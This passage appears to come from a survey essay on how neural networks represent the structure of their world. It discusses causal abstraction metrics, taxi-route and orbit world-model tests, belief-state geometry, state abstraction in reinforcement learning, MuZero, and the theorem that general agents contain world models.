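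But the mappings did work on new sentences with familiar names, so whether a mapping generalises depends on which new inputs the researcher tries, as in the problem of choosing queries. When a mapping fails, the network may lack the variable, or the search may have found a poor mapping to a variable that exists. Two different algorithms might also both predict every new case that anyone tests. The proposal therefore doesn't refute the theorem or establish which algorithm a network "really" runs, but it does give a good reason to trust some mappings more than others, which is enough for someone using the algorithm to make forecasts.

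*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) takes a more limited approach. It acknowledges that its score can't exclude mappings that someone has made complex enough to pass, but gives three precautions that make such mappings harder to construct: keeping the groups of low-level variables separate, penalising mappings that ignore real causal influences, and intervening on several variables at once.

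### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks work in the same way without identifying how they work. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They make variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task, then measure how closely a linear map can match one network's activations to another's. If two networks share an interpretation, neither should be more similar to its own variants than to the other network. The score is near 1 if similarity can't distinguish the two networks and 0 if each is always closer to its own variants.

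One test of the method used hand-built networks that detect whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. The networks ran six different algorithms, four that sort the list and two that count its entries. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm had high scores. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the task of predicting who receives something, the average was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This fits earlier findings that the two families solve the task with different circuits.

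These results are encouraging because the correct answers were known for the hand-built networks. They don't resolve the dilemma, because using linear maps to measure similarity assumes much of what is in dispute. The method also doesn't identify which algorithm two similar networks share. Its practical use is to extend an interpretation of a small model to a larger one, but the small model's interpretation still needs its own evidence.

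### What a certified score covers

Other work of 2026 aims to make the scores themselves more reliable. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, points out that researchers often watch a score while an experiment runs, stop when it looks good and report a single number. The paper treats the score as an estimate of an average over a stated range of inputs and interventions, and attaches a margin of error. If the number of tests n is fixed in advance, a margin of ε holds with probability 1 − δ when

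n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

A margin of two percentage points with 95% confidence requires about 4,600 swaps. Asiaee also gives margins that remain valid if the researcher checks repeatedly or searches for failures. In tests on image classifiers and GPT-2, some apparent differences between interpretability methods had no statistical support.

The certificate applies only to the stated interventions. Swapping each variable with 10% probability is a milder test than swapping each with 50% probability, and a mapping can do well on one but badly on the other. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should always state which interventions they tested and which rival explanations the evidence doesn't rule out. For example, if changing some activations makes a language model refuse harmful requests, the experiment shows that the change causes refusals on the prompts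 tested. It doesn't show that those activations are the model's only mechanism for refusing, or that the change will work against new attempts to get around its safeguards.

Neither paper offers a general rule for which maps to allow. Asiaee's method takes the map as given, so it could certify the near-perfect score that a complex map gets on an untrained language model. The certificate would be correct, because the swaps do produce the algorithm's answers, but it wouldn't help predict how the model completes an ordinary sentence.

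## Street maps and orbits learned from sequences

Researchers can also study a trained network through its answers alone. They train it to predict sequences from a system whose structure they already know, such as the streets of Manhattan or planets moving under gravity, then ask it questions outside that task. In several experiments, the network predicted the next step almost perfectly but failed on questions that anyone with the street map or the law of gravity could answer.

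### Merging histories by their futures

Here the low-level state X is a history, everything in the sequence so far, and a good summary drops whatever makes no difference to the future. Two taxis that reach the same corner by different routes can make the same turns from there, so a summary for predicting legal turns can treat the routes as the same. Taxis at different corners usually differ in which series of turns they can make, so the summary has to distinguish them.

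In the late 1950s John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved a theorem that connects this kind of merging to finite automata, machines that have a finite number of states and move from one to another with each symbol they read. Suppose we merge two histories whenever exactly the same continuations are allowed after both. If this leaves a finite number of groups, a finite automaton can keep track of the rules, and the smallest such automaton has one state for each group.

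Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, treat sequences governed by probabilities. They put two histories in the same causal state if

P[future | first history] = P[future | second history]

for futures of every length. They prove that the causal state is a sufficient summary of the history. Any other summary that predicts equally well must make all the same distinctions, perhaps along with some useless ones, so none has a lower entropy. (The word "causal" is weak here. It concerns what tends to follow what, not the effects of interventions.)

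Barnett and Crutchfield (2014), in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, give an example called the Even Process, a string of 0s and 1s in which the 1s always come in blocks of even length. After an even number of 1s, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. After an odd number, it must be 1. The only part of the history that helps predict later digits is whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is odd or even. It is even two thirds of the time, so this summary has an entropy of 0.918 bits, however long the history is. Keeping the last ten digits instead would take more memory and predict less well, because if all ten are 1s, the block may have begun earlier and its length so far could be odd or even.

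A summary of the past can predict the next symbol as well as possible and still merge histories that differ in what they predict later. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, describe a process that repeatedly produces a 0, a 1 and then a random binary digit. Suppose an observer starts watching at an unknown point in the cycle. If the first two digits are 0 and 1, the random digit comes next, followed by a 0. If they are 1 and 0, either one is equally likely to have been the random digit. The next digit is then also equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the digit after that is a 1 three times in four. A summary that kept only the forecast for the next digit would therefore merge these two histories, even though they give different forecasts for the digit after it.

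### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested whether transformers learn to merge taxi routes correctly. They took the pickup and drop-off points of real rides and generated routes on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence listed the origin, the destination and the compass direction of every move. One transformer learned from 2.9 million shortest routes and another from 91 million random walks. A third, trained on shortest routes for randomly altered street lengths, did about as well as the first.

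The models did very well on the usual measures. Between 96% and 99% of the routes they generated for new pairs of origin and destination were legal. The model trained on shortest routes generated the shortest possible route 97% of the time. A linear probe could read the taxi's current intersection from the activations more than 90% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues use a variant of Connect-4 to show why accuracy on the next step is weak evidence that a model has learned the rules. Players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. Every column that isn't full is a legal move, so a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will choose a legal move in more than 99% of positions. A model that is nearly always right about the next move may therefore have recovered none of the rules, although one that was right in every position would have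 recovered them all.

They therefore designed two tests based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem. The compression test takes two routes that lead to the same intersection, with the same destination, and checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after both. The model accepts a continuation if it gives every move a probability above 1%. The distinction test takes two different situations and finds the shortest continuations that are legal in only one of them. Recall is the share of these that the model gets right, and precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are correct.

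| Training routes | Next move legal | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | almost 100% | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Random walks | almost 100% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

The model trained on random walks was very good at telling situations apart, but it often treated two routes to the same place as if they led to different places.

Vafa and colleagues then tried to draw the map implied by 6,400 of this model's routes. Their algorithm used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a route required it. The resulting map had streets with impossible directions, such as one labelled northwest that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers above the rest. They also inserted random errors into correct routes, at the same rate as the model's errors. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one,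 so random errors alone don't explain the false streets in the model's map.

The errors mattered when Vafa and colleagues forced detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's move with a random legal one, always leaving a legal way to the destination. The table shows how often the model still completed a legal route:

| Chance of a forced move at each step | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
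|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 40 steps, so with a 1% chance of a forced move at each step, roughly a third of routes would include one. Since 31% of routes failed, a single forced move was probably enough to make the model fail in most cases.

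Training data made a similar difference in the board game Othello. A model trained on championship games did badly on both tests and failed as soon as the experimenters forced moves on it. A model trained on randomly generated games did well on both tests and kept playing almost perfectly under forced moves. Expert games and shortest routes cover only a small part of what the rules allow. The language model GPT-4 solved all the seating puzzles it was given but scored only 21% on compression. That result is now mainly historical, because much more capable models have replaced GPT-4.

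Later work has improved on the taxi results by changing how the models learn. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) trained models to predict several moves ahead. This made them better at recognising when two routes led to the same situation, but slightly worse at telling different situations apart. The improvement makes sense, since routes that lead to the same situation can be followed by the same long sequences of moves, and training on one move at a time gives only indirect evidence of this. A further change to the training again improved the models' ability to recognise matching situations, without making them worse at telling different ones apart.

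### Orbits without a law of gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked the same question about planetary orbits. They simulated 10 million sequences of planets orbiting a sun under Newton's laws and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each next position. On solar systems outside the training data, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Even 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets hadn't moved.

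They then tested whether the network could easily learn to predict the force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = G × m1 × m2 / r²,

where m1 and m2 are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. They fine-tuned the network, meaning that they trained it a little further, on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system. Its predictions for the other 99% were poor. In a larger test on simulated solar systems, they used symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to find the law behind the network's predictions. Five samples gave five different formulas, including

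F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m1)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m1).

The cosine formula doesn't depend on distance. A simple method that started from the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law in all five samples, so the task was feasible.

Symbolic regression returns a formula for any set of numbers. The five formulas are therefore good evidence that the network's predictions did not follow a single simple law, but weaker evidence that the network was applying five strange laws.

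The test may also have been unfair, because a planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit. A heavy planet and a light one with the same position and velocity follow nearly the same path around the sun. A summary can therefore omit the mass, which the force depends on, and still be enough to predict positions. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two true forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data, which left only the distance to account for. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion. The formula they recovered from this network, m1 × e^(−r), was also wrong.

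In a more general test that did not depend on forces, Vafa and colleagues made 100 small datasets in which the output was a simple function of the masses, positions and velocities, and fine-tuned a copy of the network on each. If the network used these quantities to learn new tasks, each copy should have given similar outputs for two sequences in nearly the same physical state. Instead, the copies often gave different outputs for similar states and similar outputs for different ones.

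An additional experiment on only five solar systems tested three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), all since superseded. The models received a planet's full path and ten values of the force, without being told that the values represented a force. Most of their estimates of the force along the rest of the path were poor.

### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's forces

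Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace part of the failure to how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate symbol. At the start of training, the network therefore represents neighbouring bins as no more alike than distant ones, and it has to learn from the data which bins are close together. Liu and colleagues examined the published network and found that it had only partly learned this. The best linear estimate of a coordinate from its symbol had an R² of 0.86. Such imprecise positions make it hard to calculate distances, and therefore forces.

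Liu and colleagues entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead. A network trained this way tends to become inaccurate over long forecasts, because each prediction becomes part of the input for the next and small errors build up. They added random noise to the past positions during training so the network would learn to correct for these errors. With the right amount of noise, it predicted orbits better than a network that used bins, however much training data the two had.

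Even so, when the network could use 100 past positions, its representation of orbits was closer to Johannes Kepler's than to Newton's. Kepler described orbits as ellipses before anyone knew the law of gravity. A linear map could read the ellipse's size, shape and orientation from the network's activations almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.998, but could read the force only at about 0.9. When Liu and colleagues limited the input to the last two positions, a linear map could read the force at 0.999 and the ellipse at only about 0.9. Two positions a known time apart are enough for Newton's method because they give the planet's present position and, approximately, its velocity.

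The networks with longer inputs also made more accurate forecasts, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. The summary closer to the physical law was therefore worse at the task the networks were trained for. Liu and colleagues speculate that it would do better in unfamiliar situations, which is plausible. For example, if something sped up a planet on a circular orbit by a tenth, its new orbit would be an ellipse that takes 42% longer to complete. Two positions recorded after the push would be enough to work this out, but at that point most of the last 100 positions would still belong to the old circle.

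This reply explains much of the original failure, but the two studies didn't run the same test. Liu and colleagues gave every star the same mass, so the force per unit of planetary mass depended only on the planet's position, while Vafa and colleagues varied the star's mass tenfold. Reading the force from the activations with a linear map also shows only that the activations contain that information. Vafa and colleagues had asked whether a network relies on such information when it learns a new task.

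### Beliefs about a hidden state

Some of the best evidence that networks recover structure comes from small artificial processes. Shai and colleagues used hidden Markov models, which move between hidden states and produce a symbol at each step. An observer who knows the rules but can't see the state can keep a belief state, a list of probabilities for the possible hidden states, and update it with every symbol. In the process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit equally likely to be 0 or 1, the observer starts by giving each stage a probability of one third. If the first digit is a 1, it is twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as the random digit, because the random digit is a 1 only half the time. The odds are therefore two to one that the random digit comes next.

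With three hidden states, every belief state corresponds to a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. For a process called Mess3, the possible belief states form a fractal inside the triangle. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on symbols from this process and looked for a linear map from its 64 activations to the triangle. The map reproduced the fractal closely and also worked on the 80% of inputs they had not used to fit it. When they shuffled the pairing between inputs and belief states, the pattern disappeared.

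Another experiment used a process that produces two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 only if those two differ. It has 36 belief states, and many of them give the same forecast for the next bit. The network's activations still distinguished these states, even though it didn't need the distinctions to forecast the next bit. Distances between activations matched distances between belief states with an R² of 0.95, but matched distances between next-bit forecasts with an R² of only 0.31. The distinctions are useful because they affect later forecasts.

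According to an earlier theorem, a recurrent network, which carries only its current state from one step to the next, must keep all such distinctions to predict as well as possible. It is less clear that a transformer must, because it can go back to the earlier symbols at every step. In this experiment, the distinctions were spread across the layers, and no single layer contained them all. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that they showed the belief states are present in the activations, but not that the network uses them to update its predictions.

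Their processes had three to five hidden states and at most three symbols, far fewer than any natural language would need. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports the same geometry in recurrent networks as well as transformers. It also interprets attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different positions, as part of the calculation that produces the belief state. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) offers a way to search for similar patterns in large language models, where nobody knows the true hidden states, and a test to identify patterns that only look like mixtures of beliefs. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a model trained on realistic text in which researchers had hidden a variable with eight possible values. The model tracked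 the probabilities of these values. This makes it more likely that the earlier findings apply to ordinary language, although a planted variable may be easier to track than most.

### A missing model or a narrower one

The networks may have failed because they have no coherent model of their world, or because their model suits a narrower set of queries. Vafa and colleagues found some support for the second explanation in their 2025 study. They suspected that networks group together situations that allow the same next moves. On a line of five positions, for example, the middle three all allow stepping left, stepping right or staying put. When they fine-tuned networks on small new tasks, the networks tended to confuse such situations. A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.46 for telling apart boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for boards with different ones, on a scale where 1 is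 perfect. Another type of network, fine-tuned to report the whole board, often reported a wrong board that had exactly the right legal moves.

But the legal moves on a board are not enough to work out the legal moves two turns later, so no network could play from that summary alone. A transformer can go back to the full list of past moves at every turn, while a recurrent network has only its internal state and the latest move. The recurrent networks in the study still chose a legal move about 99% of the time, so their internal states must have held much more about the board. Yet they also tended to confuse boards with the same legal moves. The networks seem to have had the information but made little use of it when learning a new task from only 100 examples.

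Further results from the same study fit this explanation. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers to judge which colour had more discs on an Othello board. A transformer that had already learned to predict Othello moves was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one without that training. Predicting moves had evidently taught the network a good deal about the board, even though its results on the test with 100 examples suggested that it knew little.

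The taxi results are harder to explain this way. A model trained only on shortest routes should give a roundabout continuation a low probability even if it is legal, so its low recall on the distinction test is partly due to the test measuring something it wasn't trained to predict. That doesn't explain its score of 10% on compression. The shortest way onward from an intersection doesn't depend on how the taxi got there, so even an ideal predictor of shortest routes would merge most of these histories. The model trained on random walks still failed to merge half of them, even though its training data included all kinds of routes. The structure does seem to be partly missing from the taxi models.

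For the orbits, the narrower reading is more convincing, at least for the networks that Liu and colleagues trained. An ellipse and the planet's place on it work very well for predicting where an undisturbed planet will go, but they become unreliable when something disturbs the planet. Similarly, the routes learned from Vafa and colleagues' shortest-path data became unreliable when a street was in effect closed. Accuracy on ordinary sequences does not reveal this weakness. Both taxi models chose a legal next move almost every time, but when one move in ten was forced, one model still completed its routes and the other nearly always failed.

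## Game-playing agents that model only what affects reward

The networks trained on taxi routes and orbits had to predict whatever came next. A game-playing agent needs a model only to help it choose good moves, so the model can leave out anything that never affects the score, such as the scenery behind the characters.

Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which agents learn such choices from experience. At each step, the agent is in some state, takes an action and receives a reward, a number such as the points it has just scored. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The value of a state under a policy is the average total of the rewards that follow,

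r1 + g × r2 + g² × r3 + ...

The discount g is between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With g = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 10. The optimal value of an action is the total an agent can expect if it takes that action now and plays perfectly afterwards.

### What merged states have to share

In 2006 Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman sorted the ways of merging states into five types, which Walsh, Li and Littman list again in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. The table runs from the strictest to the loosest:

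| What merged states must share | Does planning with the groups find the best policy? | What else the groups support |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and the chances of moving to each group | Always | Play with a different discount |
| Value of every action under every policy | Always | Comparing any two policies |
| Optimal value of every action | Always | Choosing the next best action if the best is blocked once |
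| Best action and its value | Always | Judging how good a position is |
| Best action | Not always | Nothing more |

The strictest type is called bisimulation. For any two states x and y in one group, every action a and every group B, it requires

R(x, a) = R(y, a) and
sum over z in B of P(x → z | a) = sum over z in B of P(y → z | a),

where R is the reward. The second condition is the lumpability test from the example of the cat, applied to each action separately. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) describes this link.

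The loosest type can fail even in the original game. Suppose a player owns a box that is full or empty. Selling it ends the game and pays 1 if the box is full and 0.2 if it is empty. Taking something out pays 0.6 and empties the box if it is full, but pays nothing if it is empty. With g = 0.9, selling is always best. If we merge the two states and average them equally, taking something out seems to pay 0.3 each time, forever, for a discounted total of 3. A player who plans with the merged model will therefore never sell.

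*Reward-predictive representations generalize across tasks in reinforcement learning* (Lehnert, Littman and Frank, 2020) uses a three-by-three grid to show how changing the task affects two kinds of summary. An agent moves up, down, left or right and earns 1 for moving from the centre column into the right one. Bisimulation merges the cells of each column, and the resulting three groups give the same rewards as the full grid for any sequence of moves. If the game ends at the right column, the best move is always to the right, so a summary that keeps only the best action merges all the cells. Lehnert and colleagues then moved the reward to another column and shifted a barrier. The agent with three groups could still work out the best policy, but the agent with one group couldn't, because it had to know its column to choose between left and right. Neither summary would be enough if the reward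 moved to the top row.

A summary that keeps only the optimal value of each move supports fewer new tasks than bisimulation does. One example is a grid with two rows and three columns, where the discount factor g is 0.9. In the top row, entering the right column gives a reward of 0.9 and ends the game. In the bottom row, entering it gives no reward, but the next move gives a reward of 1 and ends the game. Moving right from the centre column is therefore worth 0.9 in both rows. All the other moves match too, so the summary merges the rows outside the right column. If g rises to 0.99, an agent in the top centre cell should go down first, which is worth 0.98 instead of 0.9, while an agent in the bottom centre cell should go right. With the rows merged, the agent can't tell whether it has already gone down. Bisimulation would keep the rows apart because their immediate rewards differ.

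In an example from Walsh and colleagues, the agent's state includes a colour and a counter as well as its cell, and an action that changes the colour carries a larger penalty for some colours than for others. A summary of optimal action values has to record the colour because the penalty depends on it, but a summary of only the best action and its value can omit it. With ten colours and ten counter settings, each cell has 100 states, which the first summary reduces to ten and the second to one. Even bisimulation can ignore the counter, which never affects a reward, so none of these summaries would help in a new game that rewards a counter reading of seven. Walsh and colleagues recommend keeping every feature that mattered in any earlier task, but this is safe only if the earlier tasks were varied enough.

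### States that are nearly alike

Two states rarely have exactly the same values. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, ask how much an agent loses if it merges states whose optimal values differ by at most e for every action. (It isn't enough for the states' own values to be close, because two states can be equally good for different reasons.) If rewards are between 0 and 1, the loss from any starting state is at most

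2e/(1 − g)².

The proof first shows that merging shifts the optimal value of any action by at most e/(1 − g). An agent comparing two actions may overrate one and underrate the other, so a single choice can lose up to twice that amount. The agent may make such a mistake at every step, and the discounted losses then add up to at most 2e/(1 − g)². With e = 0.01 and g = 0.9, these three limits are 0.1, 0.2 and 2, and the highest possible value is 10. With g = 0.99, the limit on the total loss is 200 but the highest possible value is 100, so the bound provides no information.

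The guarantee is much weaker for grouping states whose rewards and transitions are nearly the same, an approximate form of bisimulation. In a game with 100 states, again with e = 0.01 and g = 0.9, Abel and colleagues' formula allows a loss of about 1,800, even though the maximum possible loss is 10. Small errors in the probabilities of reaching many different groups can add up.

These are worst cases, and actual losses can be much smaller. Abel and colleagues tested merging states with similar optimal values in five small games with g = 0.95, where the bound stops being informative at e = 0.025. Merging more states did not reduce performance in one game, and reduced it very little in a game about crossing a minefield. In a taxi game, performance held up until e reached about 0.025 and then collapsed, because the agent had lost information it needed to deliver its passengers. In a game with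 random rules, performance declined gradually. They had to solve each game completely to find out which states to merge, so the method is most useful if the same grouping can be reused in later tasks.

### Learning a model from rewards and values

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, avoided choosing the groups in advance. Their agent MuZero, developed at DeepMind, has three parts that learn together:

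1. The first turns what the agent has observed, such as recent screens, into a list of numbers called the hidden state.
2. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state.
3. The third estimates the value of a hidden state and how promising each action is.

To choose a move, MuZero uses its three learned parts to simulate possible continuations, 800 per move in board games and 50 in Atari video games. In training, it follows five steps of a game it has already played and adjusts all three parts to predict the rewards, the values and the moves its search selected. Training does not require the hidden state to match the real state of the game or to contain enough information to redraw the screen.

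MuZero slightly outperformed its predecessor AlphaZero at Go, even though it searched with a learned model instead of the game's real rules, which AlphaZero used. It also beat the previous best agent, which learned without a model, in 42 of 57 Atari games.

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) gives a theory of why a model of only what affects reward can be enough. Many planning methods repeat one calculation, the Bellman update, which adds the next reward to the discounted value of the next state and averages over the possible outcomes. Two models are value equivalent if they give the same result for every policy in a chosen set and every assignment of values to states in another chosen set.

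For example, suppose an action is equally likely to lead to state A, with a value of 2, or state B, with a value of 4. A model in which the action always leads to state C, with a value of 3, gives the same update. The model is wrong about where the agent will end up, but this doesn't affect the choice of action. Under another policy, A and B might have values of 0 and 10 while C still has a value of 3. The average of A and B is then 5, so the model gives the wrong update.

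The lists of policies and values correspond to the queries in Wentworth's definition. Grimm and colleagues prove that lengthening the lists rules out more models, until only the true one is left. With ten states and two actions, a complete set of transition probabilities contains 180 numbers that can vary freely. If a model must give the right updates for two sufficiently different policies and three independent assignments of values, at most 140 can still vary, and with ten assignments none can. A short list therefore allows a much simpler model, and an agent with limited memory may do better to look for one than to fit the real transitions as closely as it can.

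### Plans that depart from the agent's habits

MuZero learns only from games it has played, so its list of policies is in effect its own recent play. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested how well the model evaluates other policies. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a simulated spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. They compared the rewards each agent's model predicted for a series of actions with the actual rewards.

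The model predicted the results of the agent's own policy almost perfectly over a step or two, but the error grew over more steps and was larger for action sequences the agent was unlikely to choose. In the pole and spacecraft games, a model from early in training gave very inaccurate predictions for the better policy that the same agent learned later. This limits how much planning can help, because a search can't find a better policy if the model wrongly predicts that policy will do badly.

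MuZero's search normally concentrates on moves its policy favours. When He and colleagues removed this preference and replaced the learned values at the end of each simulation with random play, the search failed completely in the spacecraft game and Breakout. It worked to some extent in the pole game, but much less well than the same search with the real rules. With the preference restored, planning improved on the policy in the pole and spacecraft games, but again by much less than with the real rules. He and colleagues conclude that the preference keeps the search among moves for which the model is accurate.

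This seems consistent with MuZero's success at Go, because the search there also favoured familiar moves. MuZero matched a search that used the perfect rules, even with about a hundred times more search time than in training. The experiments covered three fairly simple games without chance events, and He and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to agents with additional training goals. Still, the experiments show the same weakness as the taxi model trained on shortest routes, which was accurate on its usual routes but failed after a detour.

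### Predicting pictures or features

The Dreamer agents, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues have developed since 2019, use a model that compresses each image into a hidden state and learns to reconstruct the image and predict the reward from that state. The agents then practise on sequences that the model generates. The hidden state has to include scenery that MuZero could ignore, but it can still lose something important. If a ball covers 8 of the 33,600 pixels on a screen, leaving it out hardly affects the accuracy of the reconstructed image, so training does little to preserve it unless the ball also helps to predict the reward.

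V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025, learned from more than a million hours of video without any rewards. Parts of each video are hidden, and the model predicts the features, or numbers, that a slowly updated copy of its encoder produces for the missing parts. The encoder can learn features that omit details such as the position of every leaf on a tree, so the model doesn't have to predict them. For robot control, a further model predicts how actions will change the features, and the robot chooses actions that should bring them close to those of a goal picture. This lets the robot work towards new goals without a new reward, provided that the features record what distinguishes success from failure.

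| Model | What it learns to predict | What it can discard |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Reward, value and preferred moves | Anything that doesn't affect the score in familiar play |
| Dreamer | Images and rewards | Details that barely change the image and don't affect the reward |
| V-JEPA 2 | Features of missing or future video | Details that it can't predict, even if a later task depends on them |

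The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes EfficientZero, which combines these approaches by adding to MuZero's training a penalty for errors in predicting the next hidden state. He et al. suggest that a richer training signal like this might help a model handle unfamiliar play when data are scarce, but they didn't test the idea.

How much detail an agent needs also depends on the actions it plans with. Huang, Freed and Choset (2026), in *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models*, replace single actions with skills, which are policies that run for several steps. In their example, a driver is going to a grocery store. If the skills are single turns, the driver has to keep track of the current lane when planning. If one skill covers the whole drive, a rough position in the city is enough, because the skill handles lanes along the way. They prove that a grouping of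 states that passes the bisimulation test for a set of skills also passes it for longer skills made by chaining them. Longer skills therefore never require a finer grouping, and sometimes allow a coarser one.

In Huang and colleagues' navigation experiments, the planner's state needed less information as the skills became longer, because it could leave out details of the robot's body. Their planner had the second-best average rank in a comparison with six methods that learn without a model. This reduction in information depends on the skills working as expected. For example, if a road closure stops a drive halfway, a plan that recorded only the part of the city may not contain enough information to continue.

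### What competence at many goals requires

MuZero's model can be narrow because the agent has only one goal, a high score. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent which can achieve a wide enough range of long-term goals must have learned a model of its environment, even if nobody designed it to contain one. Their proof shows how to extract the model by watching which goals the agent chooses to pursue.

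Suppose a sticky door opens on 30% of tries. An observer gives an agent a choice of two goals. The agent can press a red button and then try to have the door open at most k times in the next hundred tries, or press a blue button and try to have it open more than k times. A perfect agent presses blue if k is 29 or less and red if k is 30 or more. By varying k and noting where the agent switches buttons, the observer learns, without touching the door, that it opens on about 30% of tries.

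The theorem applies to agents that are less than perfect. Suppose that for every goal made up of at most n subgoals in sequence, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The observer can then estimate the probability p of any transition between states with an error of at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For p = 0.3, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error bound is about 0.07. For a one-in-a-thousand event, it is about 0.005, nearly five times the event's probability, so an agent this competent might not have learned that the event can happen.

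Richens and colleagues assume that the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent must also see the whole state and not choose at random. Their result requires long-term goals, because an agent can be perfect at goals for the next step without having learned any of the transition probabilities. One can infer only which action is best from such an agent's choices.

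*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random or see only part of the state. The proof for random choices requires δ to be below one half. *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* (Goyal and Yadav) also covers partly hidden states, assuming the observer can restart the environment.

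A more serious objection is that real agents may lack the competence that the theorem assumes. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that an agent competent at every goal is "generically unattainable" in a world much larger than the agent, and that real abilities are local. Where an agent is less competent, an observer can learn less from its behaviour, and the extracted model may be inaccurate. The goals in the proof are also unlike ordinary tasks. A robot may be very good at getting through doors but unable to choose sensibly between bets on how often a door will open.

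An experiment by Richens and colleagues partly answers this. They trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Each agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing, but the observer could still extract a fairly accurate model. The model became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. However, the environment was far simpler than the ones the critics have in mind.

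Even where the theorem holds, it shows only that the agent's policy contains the information in the model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. Richens and colleagues also point out that when two things change in the same step, a perfect agent may not know which causes the other. And the theorem takes the list of states as given. If every goal in the three-by-three grid concerned columns, an agent could be perfect at all of them without recording its row.

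## Concepts that two different agents can share

Agents with different goals can keep different information about the same grid, since an agent that cares only about columns doesn't need to track rows. Agents that make identical predictions can also have different models. Suppose Alice believes a bent coin has a fixed bias, equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Bob believes a machine produces the tosses by drawing balls from an urn. The urn starts with one ball marked "heads" and one marked "tails", and after each draw the machine returns the ball and adds another of the same kind. After k heads in ten tosses, k + 1 of the 12 balls are marked "heads", so Bob gives heads a probability of (k + 1)/12 on the next toss, as Alice does. They agree on the probability of every series of tosses, even though Alice's model contains a bias and Bob's contains only the record of past draws.

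The bias is a latent variable, a quantity that a model posits to explain observations but that nobody observes directly. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous the general problem that theories can agree on everything observable and still differ in what they posit. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one agent, Alice, can be sure that her latent variable is a function of the latent variables another agent, Bob, uses. They note that people seem to translate this way easily. Babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must already have narrowed down its possible meanings.

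### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that the world has good short summaries and that many different minds learn to use the same ones. In *Natural Abstractions* (2023), Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan distinguish two claims within it. The universality hypothesis is that many kinds of mind learn similar abstractions. The redundant information hypothesis is that these abstractions are functions of information that many parts of a system hold at once. For example, one can estimate a gear's rotation speed from any small patch of it, using the average velocity of the atoms there and their distance from the axle, but one can't work out the velocity of a single atom from a distant patch.

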